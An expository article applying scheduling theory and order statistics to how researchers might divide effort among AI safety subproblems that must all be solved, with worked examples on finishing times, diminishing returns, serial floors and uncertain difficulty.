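# Dividing research effort when every AI safety subproblem must be solved: models of the last completion time

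## The question and the model behind it

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI alignment is the part of it that deals with getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend. Much of the work is research to discover things that nobody yet knows. Suppose that safety depends on a list of such insights, and that nobody gains anything until researchers have found them all. The researchers are few, and they have to decide how many of them should work on each item. They want to bring forward the last completion date, which is when the slowest item is finished. Finishing any other item early does not change that date unless it frees people to help with the items that remain.

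Most of the theory on this question comes from outside AI, from people who plan construction projects, divide processors among computing jobs or study industrial research and development. Their results apply to AI safety only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

### All or nothing

The problem rests on the conjunctive assumption that the project needs every insight on its list, each of which is a subproblem, and that a partial set of solutions is worth nothing. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives the assumption in its simplest form. A research agenda consists of problems A, B and C. Solving all three solves alignment, and the agenda fails if even one remains unsolved.

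A commenter objected with the example of a company that runs a childcare marketplace. It has two workable problems, which are balancing its marketing between parents and daycares and vetting the providers. Its third problem is a famous difficulty in distributed computing, keeping data consistent and always available when the network fails. The commenter argued that the company should clearly work on the first two. The post's author replied that the advice applies only when a solution requires every part, whereas a company can make some money after solving only some of its problems. The list of subproblems also has to be minimal, meaning that a solution needs every item on it. If someone adds "solve alignment" to a list of alignment subproblems, every other item becomes superfluous and the list shrinks to one entry, which doesn't help anyone divide up the work. Whether AI safety has this structure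 is in dispute, and the commenter doubted it.

In economics, Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods whose amount is the smallest individual contribution (weakest-link), the largest (best-shot), or, in the ordinary case, the sum of all contributions. Research problems can be classified the same way. The conjunctive case, in which every subproblem must be solved, is weakest-link. Several teams pursuing the same vaccine are a best-shot case because only one needs to succeed, while teams working on cures for different diseases add value with each cure.

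### The advice to start with the hardest part

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes a manageable problem, A, and one that looks very hard, C. The author argues that people flinch away from C. Work on A is often fun, and its tight feedback loops give a constant feeling of progress, but all of it is wasted if C turns out to be too hard to solve. The author accepts work on A that helps with C or shows how tractable C is, but warns against choosing A because C is frightening.

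Other alignment writing gives similar advice. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* defines the "Hard Parts" as the constraints that researchers run into repeatedly with no idea how to get past them, and claims that looking for them early can save several years. *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* urges readers to attack the hardest problem that they think somebody has to solve. Outside the field, Teller (2016), who runs X, a company that develops high-risk technology projects, made a similar point in *Tackle the Monkey First*. He imagined a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal, and asked how it should divide time and money between the monkey and the pedestal. He answered that the team should spend "zero time" on the pedestal.

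Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, argued for ranking tasks by how much information they yield per unit of time rather than by difficulty. This can put a quick task that might fail ahead of a long, laborious one.

Teller's real example of doing the hard part first is Foghorn, a project at X to make fuel from seawater. Building the core technology was relatively straightforward, but it was unclear whether the fuel could compete on cost. The team worked on that question first and eventually closed the project, which freed money for others. In this case, the reason to do the hard part first is that a bad answer lets people stop. The alignment post relies on much the same reasoning when it counts work on A as wasted if C fails.

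Now take away the possibility of failure. Every subproblem has a solution, nobody will give up, and the only thing at stake is the date. Work on A is then never wasted, since somebody has to do it sooner or later. A team that takes one task at a time, one of two years and one of six, needs eight years in either order. "Hardest first" buys nothing at all. (Subproblems that may be impossible bring the original reason back, and they need a different treatment.)

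The advice still contains a good intuition, but it concerns the division of effort more than the order of work. The hard subproblem is probably the one everybody will end up waiting for. The claim to test is therefore that *extra effort should go to the subproblem expected to finish last*. This restates the post's claim more narrowly, and it can be checked with arithmetic.

### The terms of the model

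The work content of a subproblem is the number of person-years, at standard speed, needed to solve it. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt similarly described difficulty as a threshold of resources at which a problem is completely solved and below which it is not solved at all. A subproblem with a work content of 6 person-years is still open after 5.9. He thought this was a reasonable simplification, although resources are not all alike and researchers have good and bad luck. Some thresholds are much easier to estimate than others. Planners can estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop, but he thought they did not know even the order of magnitude for an economical fusion reactor. He also warned that when a question is split into smaller ones, nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one of them, in which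 case progress on the others helps very little.

A subproblem's effort is the share of a fixed pool of research labour that it gets at a given moment. If ten out of forty researchers work on it, its effort is 0.25.

The speed-up function turns effort into a rate of progress. It is usually effort to the power $p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish. At $p = 0.5$, for example, four times the effort gives only twice the speed. This form comes from computing. In *heSRPT*, a paper on sharing a data centre's servers among jobs, Berg, Vesilo and Harchol-Balter (2019) gave every job a speed of $k^p$ when it runs on $k$ servers. They fitted the curve to three benchmark programs and got values of $p$ of 0.89, 0.82 and 0.69. They also cited earlier work that used 0.5 and found that other forms made no significant difference to its results. None of these numbers measures research teams.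 It seems plausible that a second researcher on the same question adds less than the first, since the two will duplicate some work and spend time talking to each other, but how much less is a guess.

Diminishing returns make researchers more productive on average when they are spread over more subproblems, which is always a reason against concentrating everybody on the hard part. With $p = 0.5$, a pool that works on a single subproblem makes one person-year of progress a year. If the same pool is split evenly over two, it makes $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ person-years of progress a year on each, or 1.41 in total.

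The completion time $T$ is the date at which researchers solve one subproblem, counted from the start. With work content $x$ and constant effort $e$ it is

$$T = \frac{x}{e^{p}},$$

so a subproblem of 3 person-years with a quarter of the pool takes $3/0.5 = 6$ years when $p = 0.5$. If effort changes along the way, one subtracts the work already done and applies the formula to the remainder.

The finishing time is the largest of the completion times,

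$$M = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

Scheduling theorists call the last completion time the makespan. If three subproblems are solved after 4, 9 and 2 years, the makespan is 9 years. Berg and colleagues mention MapReduce, a method for splitting a data analysis over many machines, which is conjunctive in the sense used here because nobody can retrieve the result until the last parallel task is done.

Minimising the finishing time generally calls for a different division of effort than getting early results, even when the subproblems are identical. For two equal jobs and $p = 0.5$, Berg and colleagues found that an even division minimises the finishing time, but that starting with 75% of the servers on one job and 25% on the other gives the lowest average completion time. For two subproblems of 1 person-year each, the even division solves both after 1.41 years. The lopsided division solves them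 after 1.15 and 1.58 years if everyone moves to the second subproblem once the first is done. This lowers the average to 1.37 years but delays the last solution by two months. A research manager who counts solved subproblems would prefer the lopsided plan, which would be a mistake if every subproblem must be solved.

The order statistics of a set of random quantities are its members sorted from smallest to largest. For completion times of 4, 9 and 2 years, the order statistics are 2, 4 and 9. The finishing time is the largest order statistic, and the theory of order statistics gives its average when difficulties are uncertain.

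The last term is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of work that a still unsolved subproblem is solved now. In the simplest case it is constant, so a subproblem that takes 6 person-years on average has a rate of 1/6 per person-year both on the first day and after ten years of failure. Berg and colleagues call this assumption "highly pessimistic" for computing jobs, since it makes a job's size impossible to predict even as the job ages.

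For research the hazard may well change with the work already done. Cotton-Barratt gave formulas for two cases of deep ignorance. In one, difficulty follows a Pareto distribution (a distribution with a long tail of very hard cases), and after $z$ units of work without success the hazard is $\alpha/z$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the thickness of the tail. With $\alpha = 1$ the hazard is 0.1 per person-year after ten fruitless person-years and 0.05 after twenty: the longer the failure, the worse the prospects. In the other case, every doubling of the resources is equally likely to contain the solution, up to some greatest plausible difficulty $y$. The hazard is then

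$$\frac{1}{z\,(\ln y - \ln z)}.$$

With $y = 100$ person-years, this comes to 0.043 after 10 person-years and falls to 0.027 at about 37. It then rises to 0.105 after 90, because the solution has to come in the few person-years that remain. So a long record of failure can lower or raise the chance that the next year's work succeeds, depending on how difficult researchers believed the problem was at the outset.

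### Two subproblems and one unit of effort

A small example with invented numbers can illustrate most of the theory. One subproblem requires an average of 2 person-years of work and the other requires 6. The pool is one unit of effort, and speed is the square root of effort, so the larger subproblem would take six years if it had the whole pool. We treat these averages as exact for now.

With half of the pool on each subproblem, both advance at 0.71 person-years a year. The smaller one is done after 2.83 years and the larger after 8.49, which is therefore the finishing time. Moving some effort to the larger subproblem shortens that time, so the advice to favour the hard part looks right at this split. But the advice combines three questions that can have different answers.

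Which subproblem finishes last depends on the effort each receives as well as its difficulty. If 95% of the pool works on the larger subproblem, it is done after 6.16 years, but the smaller one takes 8.94, so the last completion comes later than under an even split. Uncertainty can also change the order. Suppose the smaller subproblem takes 1 person-year with probability 80% and 6 with probability 20%, while the larger takes 4 or 8 with equal probability. The averages are still 2 and 6. If the two are independent, then under an even split the smaller one finishes last 10% of the time, when it takes 6 and the larger takes 4. Project planners call the probability that a subproblem finishes last its criticality index, which here is 0.1 for the smaller and 0.9 for the larger.

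Adding researchers to the subproblem that finishes last helps only as far as extra effort can speed it up. In the example with exact difficulties, moving a tenth of the pool from the smaller subproblem to the larger cuts the finishing time from 8.49 to 7.75 years if the split starts even, but only from 7.17 to 6.71 years if the larger subproblem already has 70%. If the larger subproblem were an experiment that had to run for six years however many people worked on it, it would still finish last, but any researchers added to it would be idle and save no time.

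The last question is whether effort can move later. Under a fixed split, the division chosen at the start holds to the end, and researchers who have solved their own subproblem contribute nothing more. With reallocation, they join the others. If Teller's "zero time" for the pedestal is read as a fixed split, nobody ever builds the pedestal and the finishing time is infinite. If it is read as a first stage, the pool spends six years on the larger subproblem, then two on the smaller. Reallocation also changes the result of an even split. After 2.83 years the smaller subproblem is done and the larger has 4 of its 6 person-years left. The whole pool completes those in four years, for a finishing time of 6.83 years instead of 8.49. That is slightly better than a fixed split with three quarters of the pool on the larger subproblem, which takes 6.93 years and follows the advice much more closely.

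## Dividing effort when every difficulty is known

In the running example, an even split with reallocation takes 6.83 years. Researchers who know exactly how much work each subproblem takes can finish sooner by calculating the best division of effort. How uneven that division should be depends on how quickly returns diminish, so it helps to start with constant returns.

### When the order does not matter

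With linear returns ($p = 1$), half the pool progresses half as fast as the whole pool. If people can also move freely between subproblems, every plan that keeps everybody busy finishes on the same date.

To prove this, add up the progress on all the subproblems. Subproblem $i$ advances at a rate equal to its effort $e_i$, so the total rate is $\sum e_i$. This equals 1 while everybody is working on something unsolved and is lower otherwise. After $t$ years the pool has therefore done at most $t$ person-years of work, and exactly $t$ if nobody has been idle. The whole list contains $\sum x_i$ person-years, so no plan can finish before year $\sum x_i$, and a plan without idleness finishes exactly then. For a pool of $E$ units,

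$$M = \frac{\sum x_i}{E}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the order of work, so with linear returns the running example takes 8 years even if people mix the two subproblems, as long as nobody is idle. A fixed even split takes 12 years because half of the pool has nothing to do after year 4.

The result also covers increasing returns, provided that everyone works together on one subproblem at a time. *Scheduling Preemptable Jobs on Identical Processors under Varying Availability* (Różycki, Waligóra and Węglarz, 2016) restates a theorem that Węglarz proved in 1976 about jobs that share a divisible resource such as electric power. Suppose that a fraction of the resource never gives a job more than that fraction of its full speed. Then running the jobs one after another, each with the entire resource, is optimal in any order. The proof uses the same count, except that a share $e$ of the pool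 now yields at most $e$ years' worth of full-pool progress per year, so the total is still at most one year's worth per year.

Research speed could grow faster than effort if a problem needs a critical mass of people. If speed were the square of effort, half of the pool would work at a quarter of full speed. An even split would then take 12 years, even if everybody moved to the larger subproblem after the smaller one was solved, while working on one at a time would take 8. Splitting the pool would therefore be a mistake, but "hardest first" and "easiest first" would still take equally long.

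### The best shares under diminishing returns

When returns diminish, the total rate of progress depends on how people divide themselves up, so the count above no longer settles the question. With $p = 0.5$, moving a tenth of the pool from one subproblem to the other raises the total from 1 person-year of progress a year to 1.26. In a later paper on sharing servers among computing jobs, Berg and colleagues note that standard techniques of scheduling theory fail here because they need a constant total rate. This makes their main goal, getting jobs done early on average, hard to achieve, but minimizing the finishing time is still fairly easy, and their 2019 paper treats it as a preliminary problem.

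Berg and colleagues first prove that the best plan completes all the jobs at the same moment. Suppose a plan completes them at different times. If a small amount of effort is moved from the job that finishes first and shared among all the jobs that finish after it, those jobs finish sooner. The job that lost effort finishes later, but if the amount is small enough, it still isn't last. The last completion time therefore falls, so the original plan was not the best. This argument holds as long as extra effort speeds up the later jobs.

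The shares follow from setting the completion times equal. If $x_i / e_i^{\,p}$ has the same value $M$ for every subproblem, then $e_i = (x_i/M)^{1/p}$. The shares have to add up to 1, which gives

$$e_i = \frac{x_i^{1/p}}{\sum_j x_j^{1/p}}, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_j x_j^{1/p}\Big)^{p}.$$

Each subproblem gets a share of effort proportional to its size raised to the power $1/p$. Berg and colleagues call this policy heLRPT, for "high efficiency longest remaining processing time". In the running example, $1/p$ is 2, so the shares are in the ratio $2^2 : 6^2$, or 4 to 36. The smaller subproblem gets 10% of the pool and the larger gets 90%, and both are solved after $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$ years.

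This derivation has a small gap. Berg and colleagues say that only one policy equalises the completion times, which is true of constant shares, but many plans with varying shares would equalise them too. Guermouche, Marchal and colleagues (2014) close this gap in *Scheduling Trees of Malleable Tasks for Sparse Linear Algebra*, a study of large matrix calculations on multicore computers. They credit the same rule to Prasanna and Musicus (1996), who proved it with optimal control theory, and give a simpler proof. If a task's share varies during a period in which no task finishes, replacing it with its average gets more of the task done under diminishing returns. For instance, if the smaller subproblem gets 20% of the pool in alternate years and none in the others, it advances by an average of 0.22 person-years a year, compared with 0.32 at a steady 10%. The larger subproblem also advances slightly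 more slowly under the alternating plan.

For the running example, a direct check covers every possible plan, including those that move people between subproblems. Suppose each person-year of progress counts for 2 points on the smaller subproblem and 6 on the larger. Solving both then takes $2 \times 2 + 6 \times 6 = 40$ points. With a share $e$ on the smaller subproblem, the pool collects $2\sqrt{e} + 6\sqrt{1-e}$ points a year, which peaks at $\sqrt{40}$ when $e = 0.1$. So no plan can finish in less than $40/\sqrt{40} = 6.32$ years. Reallocation therefore saves no time in this model once the initial shares are right. It can repair a bad split, but there is no reason to start with one when the difficulties are known and the subproblems share a speed-up function.

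The repair works quite well, however:

| Share on the larger subproblem | Fixed split (years) | With reallocation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.49 | 6.83 |
| 75% | 6.93 | 6.54 |
| 90% | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 95% | 8.94 | 6.78 |
| 100% | never | 8.00 |

If people move as soon as they have solved their own subproblem, starting with anywhere from 50% to 95% of them on the larger subproblem gives a completion time within about half a year of the optimum. The choice matters much more with a fixed split, particularly if too many people work on the larger subproblem. Giving it 85% of the people instead of 90% delays completion by just over two months, but giving it 95% delays completion by 2.6 years because so few people are left on the smaller one. Someone who must commit to a fixed split and isn't sure of the right one should probably err towards putting too few people on the larger subproblem,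 at least with numbers like these.

A literal version of "help the last one" is to put everybody on whichever subproblem has the most work left. Scheduling theorists call this rule longest remaining processing time. The pool would spend four years on the larger subproblem, until both had 2 person-years remaining, and would then split evenly for another 2.83 years. The total is again 6.83 years, no better than starting with an even split. For the first four years, the plan leaves nobody on the smaller subproblem, where a few people would be most productive.

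### How the shares depend on returns

The 90% figure follows from the square root. For the two subproblems to finish together, the larger has to advance three times as fast as the smaller, which takes $3^{1/p}$ times the effort: 3 times at $p = 1$, 9 times at $p = 0.5$ and 81 times at $p = 0.25$.

| $p$ | Best share for the larger subproblem | Finishing time (years) | Fixed even split (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
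| 1 | 75% | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.75 | 81% | 7.01 | 10.09 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 6.32 | 8.49 |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 6.02 | 7.14 |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 6.00 | 6.43 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the best shares approach the proportions of the work itself and the finishing time approaches the total, 8 years. As $p$ approaches 0, nearly the whole pool goes to the larger subproblem and the finishing time approaches 6 years, the time that subproblem takes on its own. Although the best shares are most uneven when returns diminish fastest, using them saves the least time there. Compared with a fixed even split, they save only 7% of the time at $p = 0.1$, but 25% at $p = 0.5$ and a third at $p = 1$. At $p = 0.1$, a single person on the smaller subproblem is nearly as fast as the whole pool would be, and the extra people on the larger one add little speed.

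Li, Ju and colleagues (2025) question the power form itself in *Optimal Parallel Scheduling under Concave Speedup Functions*, because it implies an infinite rate of return on the first bit of effort, which they consider unrealistic for many applications. They minimize a weighted sum of completion times, and for that goal the choice of curve changes what kind of policy is best. If the initial return is finite, the best policy often gives some unfinished jobs no effort for a while.

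Diminishing returns do less damage to the result about finishing time. The theorem that Różycki and colleagues restate also covers diminishing returns of any form, even if each job has a different curve. The best plan is still to work on all the subproblems in parallel and finish them at the same time. We can find this plan by picking a date, working out how much effort each subproblem needs to be solved by then, and adding up these amounts. The best finishing time is the earliest date for which the total fits within the available pool of effort.

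The shares themselves can change a lot under a different speed curve. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, assumes that part of every job can't be divided among workers. If that part is half, a subproblem that would take the whole pool $x$ years takes $x/2 + x/(2e)$ years with a share $e$. With half of the pool, the speed relative to the whole pool is 0.67, close to the square-root model's 0.71. With a tenth of the pool, it is 0.18, far below the square-root model's 0.32. The smaller subproblem then needs 18% of the pool rather than 10%, and both finish after 6.65 years. The square-root model's figure of "90% on the hard part" therefore depends on how productive very small groups are, which the model's user may know very little about.

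Subproblems can also have different curves, in which case size alone no longer determines the shares. If the smaller one had linear returns and the larger kept square-root returns, the shares would be 28% and 72%, with a finishing time of 7.08 years. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that real jobs differ in this way.

Guermouche and colleagues extend the power rule to cases where the number of processors changes over time, and prove that the best shares stay the same. If the research pool in the example doubled after three years, the best shares would still be 10% and 90%, and both subproblems would be solved after 5.35 years.

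They also allow tasks that cannot begin until others are complete. Two tasks that must be done in sequence count as one task whose size is their sum. Suppose a third insight takes 1 person-year and depends on the smaller subproblem's solution. The chain then has a size of 3, its share is $3^2/(3^2+6^2) = 20\%$, and everything is finished after 6.71 years. From the first day, the smaller subproblem gets twice the share it would get if nothing depended on it.

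### One team per subproblem

The analysis so far puts no limit on how many people can work on the same subproblem. Guermouche and colleagues timed matrix calculations on a machine with 40 cores and found that the power form fitted well, with $p$ between 0.78 and 0.95, but only up to a threshold. Beyond it, performance stalled and got worse. The threshold was lower for small matrices. Research groups may well have a threshold too, but we can't infer where it lies from measurements on processors.

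The simplest model of a threshold allows only one team at a time on each subproblem. McNaughton found the best finishing time for this case. The setting of McNaughton (1959), in *Scheduling with Deadlines and Loss Functions*, was a set of tasks for several processors, with losses for missed deadlines. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, an unfinished textbook, present the part about finishing times. If there are $m$ equally fast teams and team $i$'s identity makes no difference to the $d_j$ years that subproblem $j$ takes, the minimum is

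$$M = \max\Big(\max_j d_j,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_j d_j\Big).$$

No schedule can finish sooner, because the longest task takes one team $d_{\max}$ years whatever the other teams do, and $m$ teams can supply only $mM$ team-years of work by date $M$.

The teams can meet the bound by laying the tasks end to end on a line, cutting the line into pieces of length $M$, and taking one piece each. If a cut divides a task between two teams, one works on it at the end of the period and the other at the beginning. These two stretches never overlap, because no task is longer than $M$.

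With two teams and three tasks of 4 years each, for example, the bound is 6 years. One team spends two years on task B and then four on task C. The other spends four years on task A and then two finishing B. This assumes that a team can take over a half-solved problem from another without losing any time, which seems optimistic for research.

Suppose the pool in the running example is split into two equal teams. The average load is 5.66 years per team, which is less than the longest task, so the longest task determines the finishing time. That time is 8.49 years, the same as under a fixed even split. Reallocation helped only by letting people join the remaining subproblem, which the cap prevents.

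If teams can't hand over unfinished work either, the order of tasks matters. Suppose two teams have two one-year tasks and one two-year task. If both start with the short tasks, the work takes three years, but if one starts with the long task, it takes two. Lenstra and Shmoys show that starting the longest tasks first never takes more than a third longer than the best possible schedule, or a sixth longer with two teams. Two teams that take tasks in an arbitrary order are only guaranteed to take at most 50% longer.

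There is reason to start with the hardest part even if it is certain to be solvable, because a long task that starts late leaves the other teams with nothing useful to do at the end. Starting the longest tasks first doesn't always give the earliest finish, though. With two teams and tasks of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 years, it takes seven years, but the teams could finish in six if one did both three-year tasks and the other did the rest. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general (NP-hard), even for two teams, but it is easy for a short list of subproblems.

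A gentler cap limits the share of the pool that a subproblem can use. *Improved Scheduling with a Shared Resource* (2023) models this by giving each job a total resource requirement and a maximum share it can use at once. With linear returns and all jobs available from the start, the finishing time is again the longer of the time the whole pool would need for all the work and the longest time any job takes at its maximum share. If the larger subproblem can use only 60% of the pool, it takes at least 10 years. The smaller one needs 20% to finish by the same date, and the remaining 20% can't bring that date forward. If the larger subproblem could use 75% or more, the cap would make no difference.

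### Serial floors

A long experiment takes the same time however many people work on it, and each step of an argument may have to wait until somebody has digested the last. Call the shortest possible duration of a subproblem its serial floor, $f_i$. In the simplest version its completion time is

$$T_i = \max\Big(f_i,\ \frac{x_i}{e_i^{\,p}}\Big).$$

Extra effort shortens the time only down to the floor. How much safety research is serial in this sense is disputed, but the mechanism is simple enough to work through without settling that.

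Suppose the larger subproblem has a floor of 7 years. A share of $(6/7)^2 = 73\%$ is enough to solve it in 7 years, so the other 17 percentage points that the power rule would give it are wasted. The smaller subproblem needs only 8% to be solved by the same date. Using the remaining 18% or so of the pool on either subproblem would not make the finishing time any earlier. In general, if work on every subproblem starts on the first day, the best finishing time is the later of the longest floor and the date that the power rule gives without floors. Here that is 7 years instead of 6.32.

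If the 7-year floor applies to the smaller subproblem instead, that subproblem finishes last, even though it takes only 2 person-years of work. With the 10% and 90% shares, the larger subproblem is solved after 6.32 years. Everybody is then free to help with the smaller one, but it is still solved only after 7 years.

Starting early does help. If the pool spent six years on the larger subproblem before starting the smaller one, the finishing time would be 13 years. A floor is therefore another reason to put a subproblem first, but it applies to the one with the longest unavoidable wait, which may not be the one with the most work. A few people who start a slow experiment in the first month can save more time than a larger group that joins later.

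### When to stop helping the last one

Without caps or floors, moving people to the subproblem that would finish last always makes the overall finishing time earlier, as long as the completion times differ. This exchange argument, from Berg and colleagues, supports favouring the hard part while it is behind. It only covers where the next unit of effort should go, so it doesn't justify continuing to favour the hard part once it has caught up.

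With 10% of the effort on the smaller subproblem and 90% on the larger, both are solved after 6.32 years, and any other split delays the finish. With 91% on the larger subproblem, the smaller one takes 6.67 years. With 89%, the larger one takes 6.36 years. The same split is still best when the pool grows. Suppose the pool grows by a tenth at the outset and all the newcomers join the larger subproblem because it is harder. It is then solved after 6 years, but the smaller one still takes 6.32, so under a fixed split the finishing time hasn't changed. If one in ten of the newcomers had joined the smaller subproblem instead, both would be solved after 6.03 years.

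## How long the last of several uncertain subproblems takes

Researchers who know how hard each subproblem is can aim to finish them all on the same day. If the difficulties are uncertain, no division of effort can guarantee that. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, suppose that each subproblem has its own team working at full speed, so there is no effort to divide. In the running example, the two teams then need 2 and 6 years on average, and the whole project takes more than 6 years on average.

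### The distribution of the maximum

The project is complete by date $t$ only if every subproblem is. Let $F_i(t)$ be the probability that subproblem $i$ takes at most $t$ years. If the completion times are independent, so that the time one takes carries no information about the others, these probabilities multiply:

$$P(M \le t) = \prod_i F_i(t).$$

The mean follows from this product. Each short interval of time adds to the project's duration only if the project is still unfinished then. Adding up the probabilities of being unfinished therefore gives the average duration:

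$$E[M] = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_i F_i(t)\Big)\,dt.$$

*Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (Ross, 2003) applies both formulas to a problem from the Internet-access industry, where a company's bill depended partly on the largest number of customers online at once.

The integral is easy when every subproblem has a constant hazard rate. Completion times then follow an exponential distribution, with $F_i(t) = 1 - e^{-t/m_i}$ for a subproblem that takes $m_i$ years on average. For averages of 2 and 6 years, the probability that the project is unfinished at date $t$ is

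$$e^{-t/2} + e^{-t/6} - e^{-2t/3}.$$

The three terms integrate to 2, 6 and 1.5, so the expected finishing time is $2 + 6 - 1.5 = 6.5$ years. The 1.5 years is the average time until the first solution. Subtracting the earlier completion time from the sum of both leaves the later one.

The extra half-year comes from the cases in which the "easy" subproblem is solved last. The hazard rates are 1/2 and 1/6 per year, so there is a 25% chance that the larger subproblem is solved first. The team on the "easy" one then needs another 2 years on average, because its hazard rate is constant, and a quarter of 2 years is half a year.

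The project's duration also varies widely around the average. The median is 4.8 years, and the project has a 60% chance of finishing within 6 years, but it has a 10% chance of taking more than 13.9 years. Because a team's average time depends on its effort, researchers can use the same formula to look for the best fixed split of a shared pool of effort.

### Why plans built on averages run late

The mean of the maximum is never smaller than the largest of the means. The subproblem with the longest mean time averages 6 years here, and the project always takes at least as long as that subproblem, so the project's mean is at least 6 years. Whenever another subproblem finishes later, the project takes longer, and early solutions don't offset these delays.

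Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, proves that planning with average task times underestimates a project's average completion time unless the same chain of tasks is certain to be the longest. His example has many independent parallel jobs, each equally likely to take any time between 0 and 2 units. With eight such jobs and years as the unit, a planner who works with averages expects to finish after one year. The true average is 1.78 years, and the chance of finishing within one year is 1 in 256.

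Project planners ran into this problem around 1960. The US Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, to schedule its Polaris missile programme. PERT represents a project as a network of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. It was meant for research as well as construction, and Willard Fazar, who headed the Navy branch involved, wrote that it covered work "at the edge of, or beyond, current knowledge". Its users knew that durations were uncertain, but they usually replaced each one with its average before calculating the finishing date. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that this always underestimates a project's expected length.

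*Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (Fulkerson, 1962) offers a better estimate, which is generally still too low but never worse than the one from average task times. The method works through the network in order. Wherever tasks meet, it calculates the average time at which the last of them finishes and uses that single number in the next stage. For parallel subproblems, this gives the exact mean time at which the last one is solved.

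Fulkerson's method removes only some of the bias when subproblems involve sequences of tasks. Suppose there are two subproblems, each with two steps that must be done in order, and each step independently takes 1 or 3 years with equal probability. A plan based on averages gives 4 years. Fulkerson's method still counts each first step as 2 years but uses 2.5 years for the slower of the second steps, which gives 4.5 years. The true mean is 4.75 years. A later RAND paper, *Another Estimate of Expected Critical Path Length in PERT Networks*, proposed a more complex method whose results fall between Fulkerson's and the true value. Approximations are useful because, as Möhring explains, there is very probably no efficient way to calculate the exact mean for a large network.

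Working with averages also misleads planners about which tasks determine the finishing date. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists optimistic dates and misidentified critical paths (the chains of tasks that determine the finishing date) as known faults of the usual calculations. In the running example, a planner using only averages would expect the larger subproblem always to finish last. With exponential times, its criticality index, the probability that it finishes last, is 75%. A manager who ignores the smaller subproblem therefore has a 25% chance of neglecting the one that determines the finishing date.

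### How the wait grows with the list

Suppose now that all the subproblems have exponential completion times with the same mean $m$. With five teams at work, the first solution arrives after $m/5$ years on average, because any of the five can supply it. Four teams are then left, and the next solution takes another $m/4$ years. The last team needs $m$ years by itself. For $n$ subproblems,

$$E[M] = m\Big(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\Big).$$

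Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020) give this formula for $m = 1$ in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics*. The sum in brackets is the $n$-th harmonic number, which is 2.283 for five subproblems. If each subproblem takes 2 years on average, the expected time to finish all five is 4.57 years, more than twice the average for one. On average, 2 of those years pass between the fourth solution and the fifth.

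Harmonic numbers grow like the natural logarithm of $n$, so each doubling of a long list adds about the same amount, 1.39 years when the mean is 2. This slow growth depends on the exponential distribution's thin tail, and a Pareto distribution has a thicker one. If the shortest possible time is $a$ and the tail constant is $\alpha$, the probability of taking longer than $t$ is $(a/t)^\alpha$. Watt (2021), in *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size*, quotes exact averages for this case, and for the maximum they reduce to

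$$E[M] = a\,\frac{1 \cdot 2 \cdots n}{(1 - \frac1\alpha)(2 - \frac1\alpha)\cdots(n - \frac1\alpha)}.$$

For large $n$, this grows in proportion to $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the number of subproblems roughly doubles it. The table compares the two distributions when each subproblem takes 2 years on average.

| Subproblems | Exponential (years) | Pareto, $\alpha = 2$ (years) |
|---|---|---|
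| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 4.57 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 5.68 |
| 100 | 10.37 | 17.75 |
| 1,000 | 14.97 | 56.06 |

The Pareto times are shorter for up to a dozen subproblems. This Pareto distribution has a minimum of one year and puts most outcomes just above it, so a short list usually contains no extreme case. Thick tails can still matter when the list is short. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and the same average of 2 years per subproblem, the last of five subproblems takes 7.2 years on average. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, even a single subproblem has an infinite mean.

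If a single completion time has a finite mean, the expected maximum of $n$ independent ones grows more slowly than $n$. This result is due to Downey (1990), and Correa and Romero (2021) give a short proof in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum*. They also show that the bound can't be improved, since for any rate of growth slower than $n$, some distribution with a finite mean matches it. If the variance is also finite, the expected maximum grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

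### When nobody knows how long the list is

A research field may not know how many insights it needs. If that number $N$ is random and unrelated to how difficult the insights are, the expected finishing time is the average of the expected times for each possible $N$, weighted by probability. Suppose each insight takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 2 years. If the field needs either two or eight insights, with equal probability, the expected finishing time is $(3.00 + 5.44)/2 = 4.22$ years. If it certainly needs five, the average of two and eight, the expected time is 4.57 years.

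Using the average number of subproblems makes the estimate too pessimistic because each additional subproblem delays the finish by less than the one before. Going from five subproblems to eight, for example, adds less time than going from five to two saves. Watt notes that this holds for any distribution of difficulty, provided the subproblems are independent and alike. Using average durations, by contrast, makes the estimate too optimistic.

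The difference can be larger if the length is more uncertain. Suppose the list has at least one entry, and each entry has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The average length is still five, but the expected finishing time is $2 \ln 5 / 0.8 = 4.02$ years.

Lists with different kinds of subproblem follow the same pattern. *On the Expectations of Maxima of Sets of Independent Random Variables* (2009) proves this for systems built from several types of component, where the system lasts as long as its longest-lived component. Overlooking a few easy subproblems affects the expected finishing time far less than overlooking a hard one. In the running example, adding a subproblem that averages 2 years raises the expected finishing time from 6.5 to 6.86 years, while adding one that averages 6 years raises it to 9.2 years.

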